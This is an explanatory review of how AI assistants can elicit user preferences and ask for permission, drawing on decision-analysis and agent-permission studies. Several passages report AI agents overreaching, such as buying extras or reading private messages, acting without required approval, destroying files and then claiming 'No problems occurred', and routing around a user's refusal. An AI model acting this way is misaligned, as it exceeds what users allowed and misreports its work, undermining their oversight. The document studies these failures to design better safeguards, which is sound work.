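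A choice between two complete options is easier to understand. The academic sees a ten-hour flight for $400 next to a six-hour flight for $520. If they pick the faster flight, saving four hours is worth at least $120 to them, or $30 an hour. If the assistant then raises the price of the faster flight to $600 and the academic switches to the slower one, an hour must be worth less than $50 to them. Each further choice can narrow the range between $30 and $50, and the assistant can pick the comparison that is likely to be most informative. The academic doesn't have to come up with a number, and the range of other flights on the market doesn't affect the calculation.

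But each choice supplies only a limit, and that limit can be wrong if something other than the tradeoff affected the choice. The academic may reject the slow flight because they dislike the airport where it stops, rather than because of the four hours. People also tend to choose the option that is better on the attribute they consider most important more often than their own stated tradeoffs would justify, which psychologists call the *prominence effect*. It would make an academic who thinks of themselves as thrifty choose the cheap flight even when the saving is too small to make up for the lost time.

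*Even swaps* take a different route and do without weights altogether. The person changes one option on two attributes at once, in a way that leaves it exactly as good as before, until the two options match on one attribute and can be compared on the rest. Take these two flights:

| | Price | Duration | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layover | $400 | 10 hours | 9 a.m. |
| Direct | $650 | 6 hours | 5 a.m. |

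The assistant asks, "If the layover flight took only six hours, what price would make it as attractive as it is now?" The academic says $520. So the layover flight is as good as an imaginary one that costs $520, takes six hours and leaves at nine. This imaginary flight takes as long as the direct one, costs less and leaves at a better time. The academic should therefore book the layover, and has worked this out without putting a price on getting up at four in the morning.

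The weak point is the $520, because the academic has just made it up, and the pricing experiments with bets showed how easily such numbers change. In a decision with more attributes, each swap builds on the previous one, so mistakes can accumulate. The order of the swaps can also affect which option wins. These risks are small with two flights and one swap, but with twenty flights the method is both slow and unreliable.

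### A building code for questions

Payne and colleagues intended their building code to address problems like this. One problem they describe, quoted by Bond and colleagues, is that people "may try to solve the wrong problem" by working with objectives or options that wouldn't matter most to them on reflection. The academic could carefully weigh dollars against hours and only then remember that they have to give a talk on the day they land. An assistant should therefore help the user think of their objectives before asking how to trade them off.

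*Improving Preference Assessment* (Carlson and Bond, 2006) mentions two other guidelines, which deal with the form of the answer. Joel Huber and colleagues recommend asking in several ways with different response scales, and Philippe Delquié has people adjust the attributes of both options at once, so that the answer isn't tied to a single unit such as dollars. An assistant could combine a few choices with one even swap and show the user any disagreement between the answers instead of averaging them.

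A more demanding approach is to train people first. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a procedure in which people learn the required judgments, practise them on a familiar decision and then make the real one. Two managers of oyster habitats tried it, and their weights appeared to be free of the prominence effect. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only two people, and few users would complete such training before a routine decision like booking a flight.

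### Showing people what is available

Carlson and Bond wanted a method simpler than training and more general than a separate remedy for every bias, so they asked whether people would choose more consistently if they first read a list of the levels an attribute can take. For instance, people read that a backpack's padding could be between half an inch and an inch and a half thick, but not which backpack had which padding. They could then decide what they liked without becoming attached to a particular product.

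In each of four studies, half the participants got this kind of preparation. The researchers then changed something that shouldn't affect the choice. In the first study, they decorated the page with either dollar bills or clouds, to make people think of price or comfort. In the second, people with two holiday reservations had to say either which they would keep or which they would cancel. The last two studies added a decoy, a third hotel plainly worse than one of the original two. In the fourth study, people wrote their own list of features instead of reading one.

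| Study | People | Choice measured | What changed | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpacks | 68 | Cheaper backpack | Clouds → dollar bills | 11% → 47% | 29% → 7% |
| Holidays | 204 | Destination with no extremes | Cancel one → keep one | 44% → 64% | 60% → 64% |
| Hotels | 108 | Hotel the decoy resembles | No decoy → decoy | 55% → 79% | 82% → 75% |
| Hotels, own list | 175 | Hotel the decoy resembles | No decoy → decoy | 56% → 76% | 58% → 61% |

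Without preparation, each irrelevant change moved choices by at least 20 percentage points, but after preparation none had a statistically significant effect. The backpack result is less convincing because the prepared groups still differed by 21 points, in the opposite direction, and groups of about 17 people were too small to determine reliably whether that difference was due to chance.

In the first hotel study, preparation raised the favoured hotel's share from 55% to 82% even without a decoy. The list used to prepare people mentioned enormous pools, Jacuzzis, swim-up bars and outdoor grills, all of which the favoured hotel had. So the list may have protected people from the decoy partly by making that hotel more appealing. When people wrote their own lists in the last study, the share without a decoy barely moved, from 56% to 58%, and the decoy still lost nearly all its effect, which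 makes this study the best evidence for the technique.

Carlson and Bond acknowledge that they tested groups, not individuals, and that they can't say whether the prepared choices were better in any absolute sense. They cite an older study that comes closer to an answer. In 1980, Peter Wright and Mary Ann Kriewall surveyed high-school students about colleges a year before the students applied. Some had first read a list of college features, thought about their preferences and made a practice choice. These students' answers predicted their applications better than the other students' answers did.

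Before asking the academic for a tradeoff, an assistant could show them that flights on this route cost $400 to $760 and take six to ten hours. If the academic knows the subject well, the assistant could first ask them to name the features that matter, then add only those they missed.

### Practice, and the confidence it brings

People may also settle their preferences by making choices. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) had 84 undergraduates listen to unpleasant noises, a domain in which nobody had any experience. The noises varied in loudness, length and how many points they earned, which were worth money. During the first 20 trials, one group only read descriptions of the noises and another also heard them. A third group made easy choices, in which one of two otherwise identical noises earned fewer points. The fourth made hard choices, in which a noise that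 earned more was also worse in some way.

All four groups then chose between the noises in 45 new pairs and afterwards rated the ten noises used. Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often people had chosen a noise that they later rated lower than the alternative. The first three groups became more consistent over the 45 choices. The hard-choice group showed no significant trend, which Hoeffler and Ariely take as a sign that it had largely settled its preferences during the first stage. The total number of inconsistent choices did not differ significantly between groups in the planned comparisons, so this part of the evidence is weak.

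The finding about confidence is clearer. People who started with easy choices felt surest of their preferences, and people who started with hard ones felt least sure. Those who started with easy choices had apparently learned that choosing was easy, but nothing about which tradeoffs they would accept. An assistant could produce the same false confidence if it begins by asking the user to choose between a cheap, fast flight and an expensive, slow one, perhaps to get them used to the format.

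In another study by Hoeffler and Ariely, 39 students each made 12 choices among three microwave ovens and then rated all the ovens. In 60% of the first six choices and 49% of the last six, they passed over an oven they later rated higher than the one they chose. They also became faster. Hoeffler and Ariely present this as growing stability, and it probably is, but even the later choices conflicted with the ratings nearly half the time, and random choices would have done so about 67% of the time. The later choices were also closer in time to the ratings, which may explain some of the improvement.

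So two or three practice choices are unlikely to give the academic a stable sense of what an hour is worth. They may help if they involve real sacrifices, and the assistant should probably give the later answers more weight than the first.

### Hard tradeoffs and refused ones

Some people don't answer tradeoff questions because they find them too hard, and others because they object to them. *Incorporating Value Trade-offs into Community-Based Environmental Risk Decisions* (Gregory, 2002) gives six reasons why the questions can be hard. The choice may involve several unlike values, its consequences may be uncertain, and the situation may be unfamiliar. Careful thought takes effort, people may feel angry or distrustful about the process, and their values may change as they learn. Clearer questions can help with all six, but they can also add stress. In an experiment Gregory ran with two colleagues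 (about 50 adults per group), people who got fuller information about values and tradeoffs felt more stress than those who got less encouragement to face them.

Some people instead refuse to make a tradeoff on principle. The psychologists Alan Fiske and Philip Tetlock write about *taboo tradeoffs*, such as putting a price on something sacred, which people experience as a threat to the social order. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca use the term *protected values* for values that people won't trade for others, especially for money. These values are often rules about actions, and the amount at stake makes little difference to the people who hold them. Those people may refuse to answer a question about a tradeoff, or may give a meaningless number.

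Suppose the academic keeps the Sabbath and doesn't fly on Saturdays. The question "How much cheaper would a Saturday flight have to be?" is insulting, and any figure they typed would be worse than no answer, because in an additive value function a large enough discount would then make up for Saturday travel. A rule of this kind belongs outside the function. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) describes a suitable way to apply it, which is to set an absolute minimum that removes unacceptable options before anyone weighs the rest. The assistant would remove the Saturday flights and then ask about price and time.

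A refusal to make a tradeoff can be hard to recognise from outside. Gregory notes that people facing an unfamiliar decision often rank the options by a single attribute. "Always book the cheapest" may therefore be a principle about spending public money, or a way of avoiding a tiresome calculation. The assistant could find out by asking whether the person would keep to the rule as the sacrifice grew, but for someone with a real principle this amounts to haggling over it. Past behaviour isn't a safe guide either, because, as Gregory points out, people who care about global warming still drive to the corner shop and feel bad about it. One Saturday flight in the academic's records doesn't show that the academic is willing to trade the rule for other benefits.

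Gregory advises getting people's permission before using these methods on sensitive matters. In a Washington state project that compared sites for storing hazardous waste, a local Native American nation agreed to let distance from known sacred sites stand in for the preservation of its culture. Nobody thought this captured cultural identity fully, but everyone involved preferred it to leaving culture out.

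An assistant can ask for permission in one line: "Would you consider a Saturday flight if it were much cheaper, or should I leave those out?" The user should be able to rule out Saturday flights without giving a reason, and the assistant shouldn't ask again each time it finds a bargain. "I don't know yet" needs to be a separate answer, because a user who gives it may welcome two sample flights to compare. "That isn't up to me" also needs to be separate, because the academic may not object to trading money for time but may think that the department, which is paying, should decide how much.

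## Questions about permissions

When the academic hands over the trip, the assistant could ask, "May I change your bookings without checking with you?" To answer, the academic has to foresee what the assistant might do, such as switching airlines or paying a change fee. They have to judge these actions in circumstances that may never arise, and give one answer for all of them. A tradeoff question would at least give them two flights and two prices to compare.

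Once the airline has cancelled a flight, the academic only has to say yes or no to a particular seat at a particular price. But the assistant may need to ask at three in the morning, when the academic is probably asleep. If it also asks before every search, message and calendar entry, the academic might as well book the trip without it.

### Rules, approvals and review by a model

An assistant can ask the user for a rule in advance or for approval of each action. Alternatively, a separate model can review the actions and pass only the doubtful ones to the user. Rules reduce interruptions, but the user has to foresee the situations they should cover. Approving each action avoids that problem but takes the user's attention every time. Review by a model requires little from the user, but the user may not know what the model lets through or why.

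Commercial products use all of these, though not always openly. *How Agents Ask for Permission* reports tests of five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action covered by a permission, and the testers found no way to grant approval in advance. In its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they could not set any permissions, and it opened Gmail without asking. Anthropic's chatbot Claude offered "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". Yet under "Needs approval" it once created an email draft without asking, apparently because a model had inferred permission from the request. If so, a user who picks that setting is letting a model determine when approval is needed, which the label does not make clear.

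People with unformed preferences will probably want to change their rules once they see how the rules work. Only six of the 21 research systems in the same survey clearly let them do so. Two others turned a one-time decision into a lasting rule and gave users no way to reverse it.

### One simulated day under three systems

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, August 2026) compares rules, approvals and model review on the same tasks. Yan recruited US adults who did not work in software and analysed the results of 113 of them. Each participant supervised an assistant that attempted 18 actions during a simulated day of email, errands and travel. The user's requests required 11 of these actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan calls *overreach*, went beyond the requests, such as buying a $25 lounge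 pass or reading private messages.

The 34 people in the approval group decided on every action. The 44 people in the review group decided on only ten actions, including all seven overreach actions, because a language model had already allowed the other eight, which were all required. The 35 people in the rules group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

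People who had written their own rules blocked less overreach than people in the other two groups. Their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than the approval group's (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than the review group's (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from the approval group remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most of the required actions went through in all three groups.

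Rules reduced the number of prompts from 18.0 per person in the approval group to 10.9. But setting the rules also took time, and the total was 129 seconds, compared with 142 in the approval group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The review group, which wrote no rules, had 10.0 prompts per person and took 120 seconds.

Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, which might have distorted the comparison. Among the 94 people from the initial randomised sample, however, the gaps were slightly larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points.

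The overreach went ahead mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules sent 199 of the 245 overreach attempts in this group back to the person who had written the rule, and people explicitly approved 133 of them. Another 15 attempts ran automatically under "allow", bringing the total that went ahead to 148.

The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when a prompt asked them about it.

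| Overreach action | Approval group | Review group | Rules group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

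The figures for the rules group leave out everyone who had chosen "never" or "allow" for the category, and those who had chosen "never" would presumably have refused. This omission makes the group look more permissive than it was, but it explains only part of the gap. If we count every attempt, whatever the rule, 60% of the overreach went ahead in the rules group and 40% in the approval group.

The approval group answered the most prompts and blocked the most overreach, so tiredness is not an obvious explanation either. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt protected and read the prompts less suspiciously. Yan did not ask them for their reasons.

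Overreach also isn't always harmful. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked about the call to the airport agreed to it, and many travellers would be glad of such a call. People can reasonably extend a request when the assistant suggests something useful. Usefulness seems less likely to explain why people let it read private messages, but the messages were fictional and nobody had anything to lose.

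### What people mean by "ask"

People who choose "ask" may clearly want to make the decision themselves, may not yet have a settled view of what to decide, or both. In Yan's study, setting spending to "allow" would have permitted the lounge pass as well as the airport ride, and "never" would have blocked both.

Yan's data allow a partial check. Before the simulated day, everyone judged two examples in each category, choosing from the same three answers. For the rules group, this gives 140 pairs of answers to compare with the 140 rules.

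| Answers to the two examples | Pairs | Became an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Different from each other | 66 | 53 |
| "Ask" both times | 52 | 51 |
| "Allow" both times or "never" both times | 22 | 10 |

When people treated the two examples differently, no single rule could reproduce both answers, so "ask" was a sensible way to keep the distinction. In the bottom row, people gave the same firm answer to both examples, but in nearly half the cases they would not extend it to the whole category. Both patterns suggest that the categories were too broad. The middle row is harder to interpret, because people who want to inspect every purchase and people who don't know what they want would both answer "ask" twice.

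People did not always stick to their firm answers. In 56 cases, a person had said beforehand that the assistant should never do something, then set the category to "ask" and later received a prompt about that action. They approved it in 24 of these cases. They may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the details, or they may have come up with the earlier "never" on the spot.

In the private-data category, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", even though both actions in it were overreach and "never" would have had no downside. This does not settle the matter, because they did not know which actions would come up, and it was reasonable to want to keep the option open. To separate the explanations, a study would have to vary how broad the categories are and offer both "I don't know yet" and "I want to decide each time" as answers. It would also have to check whether people choose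 "ask" simply because it is the middle option.

People were similarly reluctant to commit in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, a November 2025 study that put data requests to about 200 people. They could always share an item, share it this once, refuse this once, or never share it. On average they chose "always" 34% of the time and "never" 11%, so more than half of their decisions applied only once. The researchers then built a model that predicted people's choices correctly 85% of the time, but they trained and tested it only on "always" and "never" answers. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model can answer for someone who chose to be asked again.

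### Prompts that hide the consequence

Even someone with settled preferences can't answer a permission question if they can't tell what saying yes would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports about coding agents that had destroyed, corrupted or leaked files, or had weaknesses that could lead to this. Problems with the user's review of the agent's actions were a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, users couldn't tell from the prompt what they were approving. Some reports involved both problems.

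In one example, a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace a single word in a file. Codex requests approval for a chain of commands that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement and searches for the result. The commands only change "hello" to "replaced" in one file, but the user has to work this out from the code. Codex also offers to stop asking about the editing command, which would allow the same kind of edit to any file without approval. Short commands can be just as hard to judge, because approving a routine-looking command like `python3 setup.py` permits whatever the script contains.

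More careful wording would not always help, because the agent may be unable to predict what a command will do. In the reports that show how the agent reacted, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened. One reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

Zhong and colleagues therefore moved most of the review to a point after the command has run. Their filesystem, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes in a temporary area. At the end, it lists the altered files, and the user accepts or discards the changes. Reading a secret can't be undone this way, so YoloFS asks before the agent opens a protected location and names the file. On 112 routine tasks, the coding agent Claude Code needed 0.4 responses per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and succeeded about equally often. A script supplied the responses, so the test shows that the system asks fewer questions but not that people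 answer them better.

The reports can't show how often uninformative prompts cause damage, since people rarely publish accounts of prompts that worked. Travel prompts can be uninformative too. "Run modify_booking?" could mean changing seats on the same plane or losing a non-refundable ticket.

### Approval fatigue

People who receive too many prompts stop reading them. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people had to notice the change and admit it. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

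The same paper cites a 93% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code. A rate that high makes an approval weak evidence of a preference, though it doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the requests may be fine. An assistant that sees the academic approve ten hotel charges in a row might conclude that it has permission to book hotels freely, when the academic could have approved them out of impatience. For this reason, the paper advises designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences.

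People pay attention again when a request looks risky or odd. About three-quarters of the practitioners said they checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Two-thirds were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task. So it seems sensible to save prompts for consequential or surprising actions and let the assistant search for flights without asking.

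A refusal can be as unclear as an approval. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and took another route. The interviewee could not tell whether Codex was still respecting the limit. The prompt had no way to record whether "no" meant "not this command" or "don't attempt this at all". If the academic refuses a $200 change fee, the assistant needs to be told whether it may look for a cheaper change or should leave the booking alone.

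Grouping questions can also reduce interruptions. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examines when people should check an agent's work for mistakes, which differs from giving permission but involves similar trade-offs. An early mistake can spoil everything that follows if people check only at the end, but one participant in a preliminary study remarked that people who check each step might as well do the job themselves. The researchers placed checkpoints where a model predicted the lowest total time. Of 48 people, 81% preferred this to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time.

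An assistant could likewise ask all its questions about the flight, hotel and airport transfer before the first payment. Timing is less flexible for permission questions than for error checks, though, because an assistant has to ask about an irreversible purchase before making it, while an error check that comes a few steps late only means repeating some work.

### What makes a permission question answerable

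The evidence so far suggests that people can answer a permission question more easily if it has a limited scope and describes the actual case, the consequence of the action, and whether they can undo it. Researchers have tested some of these features, mostly in small studies.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what the permission prompt should show. In one of their scenarios, a user wants an assistant to send an auditor only summary totals. The assistant later asks to send a file called report.csv. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks innocent, so nobody could tell from this last step alone that the assistant built the file from the raw invoices.

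The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each person used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
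| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated in words | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from the added facts. The effect of stating the consequence is uncertain. Between the last two groups, which had the same information, stating the consequence was associated with 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals after adjustment, but the difference could be anywhere from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests whether or not the prompt stated the consequence.

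The fullest prompt also took twice as long as the shortest, and people found it considerably more demanding. An assistant that used it for all 18 actions of Yan's simulated day would probably tire people so much that they stopped reading the prompts. In Hossain and colleagues' study, half the requests were bad, which kept people more alert than ordinary use would.

The actual case also includes the purpose of the request. In the study of data requests, people shared an unneeded item 78% of the time when they thought the task required it, and 38% of the time when they recognised that it didn't. So a prompt for the academic's passport number should include the reason the booking requires it. This helps only if the reason is true, since people seem quite ready to believe a false one.

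*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting users limit the scope of a lasting permission. Under the usual choice between "Allow" and "Always allow", a user who picks "Always allow" when an assistant wants to email a financial report may let it send any attachment to anyone from then on. In the proposed version, the user can grant lasting permission for certain files and recipients, and the system asks again when a request goes beyond them. Sixteen people tried both versions. They granted lasting permission 3.5 times as often when they could limit it, and 15 of them preferred this version.

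This fits the idea that many people choose "ask" because the rules on offer are too broad. But the study is small, and although it shows that people like limited rules, it doesn't show that those rules later work the way people want. People might also grant too much because the limits make them feel safe.

Some subjects seem to need a narrower scope than others. In the study of data requests, about 85% of people were consistent, choosing either share or don't share for every item to do with entertainment or the smart home. For travel, shopping and finance, only 32% to 44% were. Within travel, people chose "always share" for 44% of requests involving their calendar, but for only 18% of those involving their cloud drive, where the documents included passport scans. A single rule about "travel data" would be wrong for many people.

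Reversibility has the least direct evidence. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* relied on backups and version histories to recover from an agent's mistakes, and the paper recommends that prompts include whether and how an action can be undone. None of these experiments tested whether this information changes people's answers.

Now suppose the airline has cancelled the academic's flight, and the assistant shows this prompt:

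> Allow modify_booking (auto=true, fare=any)? **Allow once / Always allow**

The academic can't tell what will happen, what it will cost, or what "always" covers. A better version might read:

> The airline has cancelled your 9 a.m. flight tomorrow. I can book you on the 11 a.m. flight, which still gets you there before the conference dinner. It costs $85 more, and I would charge that to the department's card. You can cancel for a full refund until 8 a.m. May I book it?
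>
> - Yes, book this flight.
> - Yes, and for the rest of this trip, rebook any cancelled flight if the new one costs up to $100 more and arrives in time.
> - No, show me other flights.
> - No, leave my booking alone.

| Feature | In the new prompt | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Named consequence | $85 more, on the department's card | Yes, but the separate effect is uncertain (Hossain and colleagues) |
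| Actual case | The 11 a.m. flight, and why the academic needs it | Yes. Exact details went with fewer unsafe approvals, 43.3% against 55.0%, in groups of 20 people (Hossain and colleagues) |
| Can be undone | Full refund until 8 a.m. | Not for its effect on people's answers. Zhong and colleagues tested reversible changes with a script in place of the user |
| Limited scope | This trip, up to $100, arrival in time | Yes, for how often people choose it and whether they like it (Li and colleagues) |

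The academic is offered a rule just after a real case has made them think about what they would accept. They may find $100 easier to judge now than on the day they handed over the trip, although nobody has tested that order either.

If the airline cancels at three in the morning, the academic won't read even the better prompt. The assistant could ask a narrower question in advance: "If the airline cancels a flight while you're asleep, may I book a fully refundable seat and check with you in the morning?" The academic can answer this without knowing which flight or what price, because a wrong booking would cost them nothing if they cancel it in time.

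## Examples, drafts and explanations in place of abstract questions

The academic also needs a hotel. If the assistant asks what kind they like, they will probably say something like "quiet, not too expensive", which rules out very little. If it shows them three hotels near the conference instead, they may reject the first because the room has no desk and they still have slides to finish. They would not have thought to mention a desk when asked what they like.

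### Noticing what one could not describe

To describe a preference, a person has to remember that a feature exists, have a word for it and imagine how it will matter. An example makes all of this easier. When business students saw a list of objectives, they recognised some that they had failed to write down themselves. Similarly, the academic can recognise a forgotten feature in a photograph. The photograph also shows the features in combination. Someone who wants a hotel close to the venue may not want one that is also above a nightclub.

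In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied this with small apps that a language model builds on request, such as a budget planner. Ten people first reviewed finished apps, saying what they would keep and suggesting 332 changes. In the main study, 12 people used a system that marked parts of each app with a question or an alternative design. They said that 63% of the 169 preferences they rated had come from seeing the mark and had not been on their minds before. People may misjudge where a preference came from, so this figure is only a rough guide.

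An abstract question can also get a misleading answer. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) describes a student who wants an unfurnished place close to the university. The search tool first asks whether she wants a room, a studio or an apartment. She doesn't mind which, but she answers "apartment" because she knows apartments are more likely to be unfurnished. The tool then steers her away from the option that would suit her best, an unfurnished studio five minutes from the university.

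The apartment is a *means objective*, something people ask for because they think it will get them what they want. Our academic does the same if they ask for a four-star hotel in the hope of getting a desk. The answer is sincere and easy to give, so neither the academic nor the assistant has any reason to doubt it.

### Searching by complaint

Since the 1990s, designers have built search tools that don't require users to answer questions about preferences they don't yet have. In *example critiquing*, the tool shows an option, the user says what is wrong with it, and the tool uses the complaint to find a better one. Users can bring up any feature in any order.

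Some early tools, such as a family of systems called FindMe, worked only from the current example. The user would say "like this, but cheaper", and the tool would look for the most similar option that was cheaper. Viappiani and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Four of the flats in their example are:

| Flat | Monthly rent (francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
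| A | 400 | Room | 17 | Yes |
| B | 600 | Apartment | 14 | No |
| C | 600 | Studio | 5 | No |
| D | 800 | Apartment | 7 | No |

The student starts by asking for a low rent and sees flat A. She complains that it is furnished and gets B. She says that B is too far away and gets D, the most similar flat within ten minutes. D is too expensive, so the tool shows her B again, because it doesn't keep her earlier complaint about distance. She can alternate between B and D indefinitely without seeing C. A tool that adds each complaint to a running list of her preferences goes from A to B to C.

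Remembering complaints doesn't help with features the user never sees. Suppose someone wants a cheap laptop with a long battery life. The closest matches may all weigh about three kilograms, so nothing prompts the buyer to think about weight. In 1997 a travel tool called ATA tried to solve this by adding extreme examples. Viappiani and colleagues instead add options that would become the best choice if the user had one more preference. One such option would be a slightly more expensive laptop that weighs half as much.

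They tested the idea on a website for student housing. Among 63 active users, those who saw six close matches added an average of 0.64 preferences during the search. Those who saw three matches and three of these suggestions added 1.46, in about the same number of rounds.

In a second study, 40 people searched for a flat and then looked through all 100 to decide which was really best for them. Of those who began with the plain version, 45% had found that flat, compared with 72% of those who began with suggestions. Both groups then switched versions. The first group's rate rose from 45% to 80%, which is the paper's headline improvement of 78%, but they had already searched once. The second group did no better on their second search, at 67%, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the first group's rise. The groups were small, but the measure is unusually good because it compares each person's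 choice with the one they made after seeing every flat.

### Examples made to order

A housing website can take examples from its catalogue, but many tasks have no catalogue. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, make up its own examples. They call the approach GATE, for generative active task elicitation. The model interviewed each person for up to five minutes and then predicted their answers to new cases. In each interview, it either invented cases for the person to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended ones. Other people instead wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, in one part of the study, judged ready-made examples.

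The 388 participants worked on three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. In six of ten comparisons, GATE predicted people's answers better than their own written paragraphs did, and in seven of ten when speed also counted. People generally found judging cases or answering yes-or-no questions less demanding than writing the paragraph.

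The email task shows why a written rule may be worse than a few examples. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". The rule was probably a list of the endings that came to mind. In this task, the model's predictions were even slightly worse with participants' paragraphs than with no information about the participants, although Li and colleagues say this could be chance.

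For articles, open-ended questions worked particularly well, and clearly better than asking people to judge ready-made examples. This makes sense because people know their hobbies and can list several in one sentence, whereas their judgment of an article about tennis shows at most whether they like tennis. Similarly, to find out when the conference starts, it makes more sense to ask the academic than to show them five sample itineraries.

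### Choosing between a question, an example and an explanation

Saracay and colleagues, whose novice hiker had never heard of tread depth, offer a way to tell these cases apart. Their model, COPREF (short for co-constructed preferences), borrows a distinction that economists introduced in the 1970s for what consumers need to know before they can judge a product. It sorts the features of an item into three types:

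| Type of feature | What helps the user form a preference | When shopping for clothes | On the conference trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A question | Size | Travel dates |
| Experience | An example | Overall style | Atmosphere of a hotel |
| Credence | An explanation | Viscose or lyocell fabric | One ticket or two separate ones |

In the model, F is the set of all features that could matter, and S_t is the subset on which the user has formed preferences by turn t. A feature joins S_t when the assistant brings it up in a suitable way. Questions work only for search features, however well the assistant words them. Examples work for search and experience features, and explanations work for search and credence features.

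The last row of the table matters more than it might seem. The cheapest route to the conference may combine tickets from two airlines that have no agreement with each other. "Do you mind separate tickets?" means little to someone who has never missed such a connection, and photographs of the two planes won't help. The assistant has to explain:

> Flight B is $110 cheaper because it is two tickets from different airlines. If the first plane is late and you miss the second, you may have to buy a new ticket for the rest of the journey. Flight A is a single ticket, so the airline would have to find you another seat. Would you take that risk to save $110?

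To check the model, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater with an AI assistant's help. Each person saw ten questions, on features such as price, neckline and material. They could type an answer, say they didn't care, or say they weren't sure and ask for either examples or a short explanation. People who asked for help got it and then saw the question again.

Nobody answered all ten questions directly. Eleven people asked for both kinds of help at some point, and the other 14 asked for only one kind. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation. The kind of help people wanted depended on the person as well as the feature. Gender was the only feature that everyone treated the same way, while requests for explanations concentrated on a few technical features such as shoulder style.

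These percentages don't show that examples work better than explanations. People chose which kind of help to get, and those who asked for explanations may have had harder questions. No group saw the same question twice without help, and some people might have typed something the second time anyway. Any text in the box counted as a preference, and nobody checked whether that preference lasted or led to a better sweater. The study does show that people will say they are unsure when a button lets them. An assistant could easily offer the same four answers.

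The buttons help only people who realise that they don't know enough. The student who asked for an apartment and the participant who insisted on ".com" would both have typed an answer without pressing one. If the academic has never heard of separate tickets, they will answer "the cheapest, please" without hesitation, so the assistant has to explain separate tickets without being asked.

### Assistants that ask and never explain

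Saracay and colleagues built COSHOP to test whether AI assistants do this. In it, assistants help simulated shoppers find clothes, films or books. Each shopper is based on a real customer's records, and the target is the last item that person bought or rated highly. The shopper starts with preferences about only a few features and gains others by the rules above. After up to five turns of conversation, the assistant searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper then picks one, using only the preferences formed by then, and the shopper and assistant succeed if that item is the target.

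So an assistant may not learn enough to find the right item, or it may find the item but leave the shopper unable to recognise it. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, put the right piece of clothing among its five recommendations 65% of the time, but the shoppers picked it only 56% of the time. This was the best result for any of the five models in any of the three catalogues.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched well when it received the shopper's full preferences at the start, succeeding in 94.3% of cases. When it had to help the shopper form them, it succeeded in 27.6%. Part of this drop would occur even with shoppers who knew exactly what they wanted, because five turns are too few to ask about everything. The results for GPT-5.2 better separate the effect of the turn limit from that of unformed preferences. It succeeded in 57.0% of cases when questions could bring out every preference, and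 in 27.7% when some preferences required examples or explanations.

All five models typically gave no explanations, and none of them helped a shopper form a preference about a credence feature, even though their instructions included a summary of the theory. They asked many questions instead. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 only asked shoppers to confirm what they had already said. For example, when one shopper requested a film with a strong female lead, the model asked how strict that requirement was.

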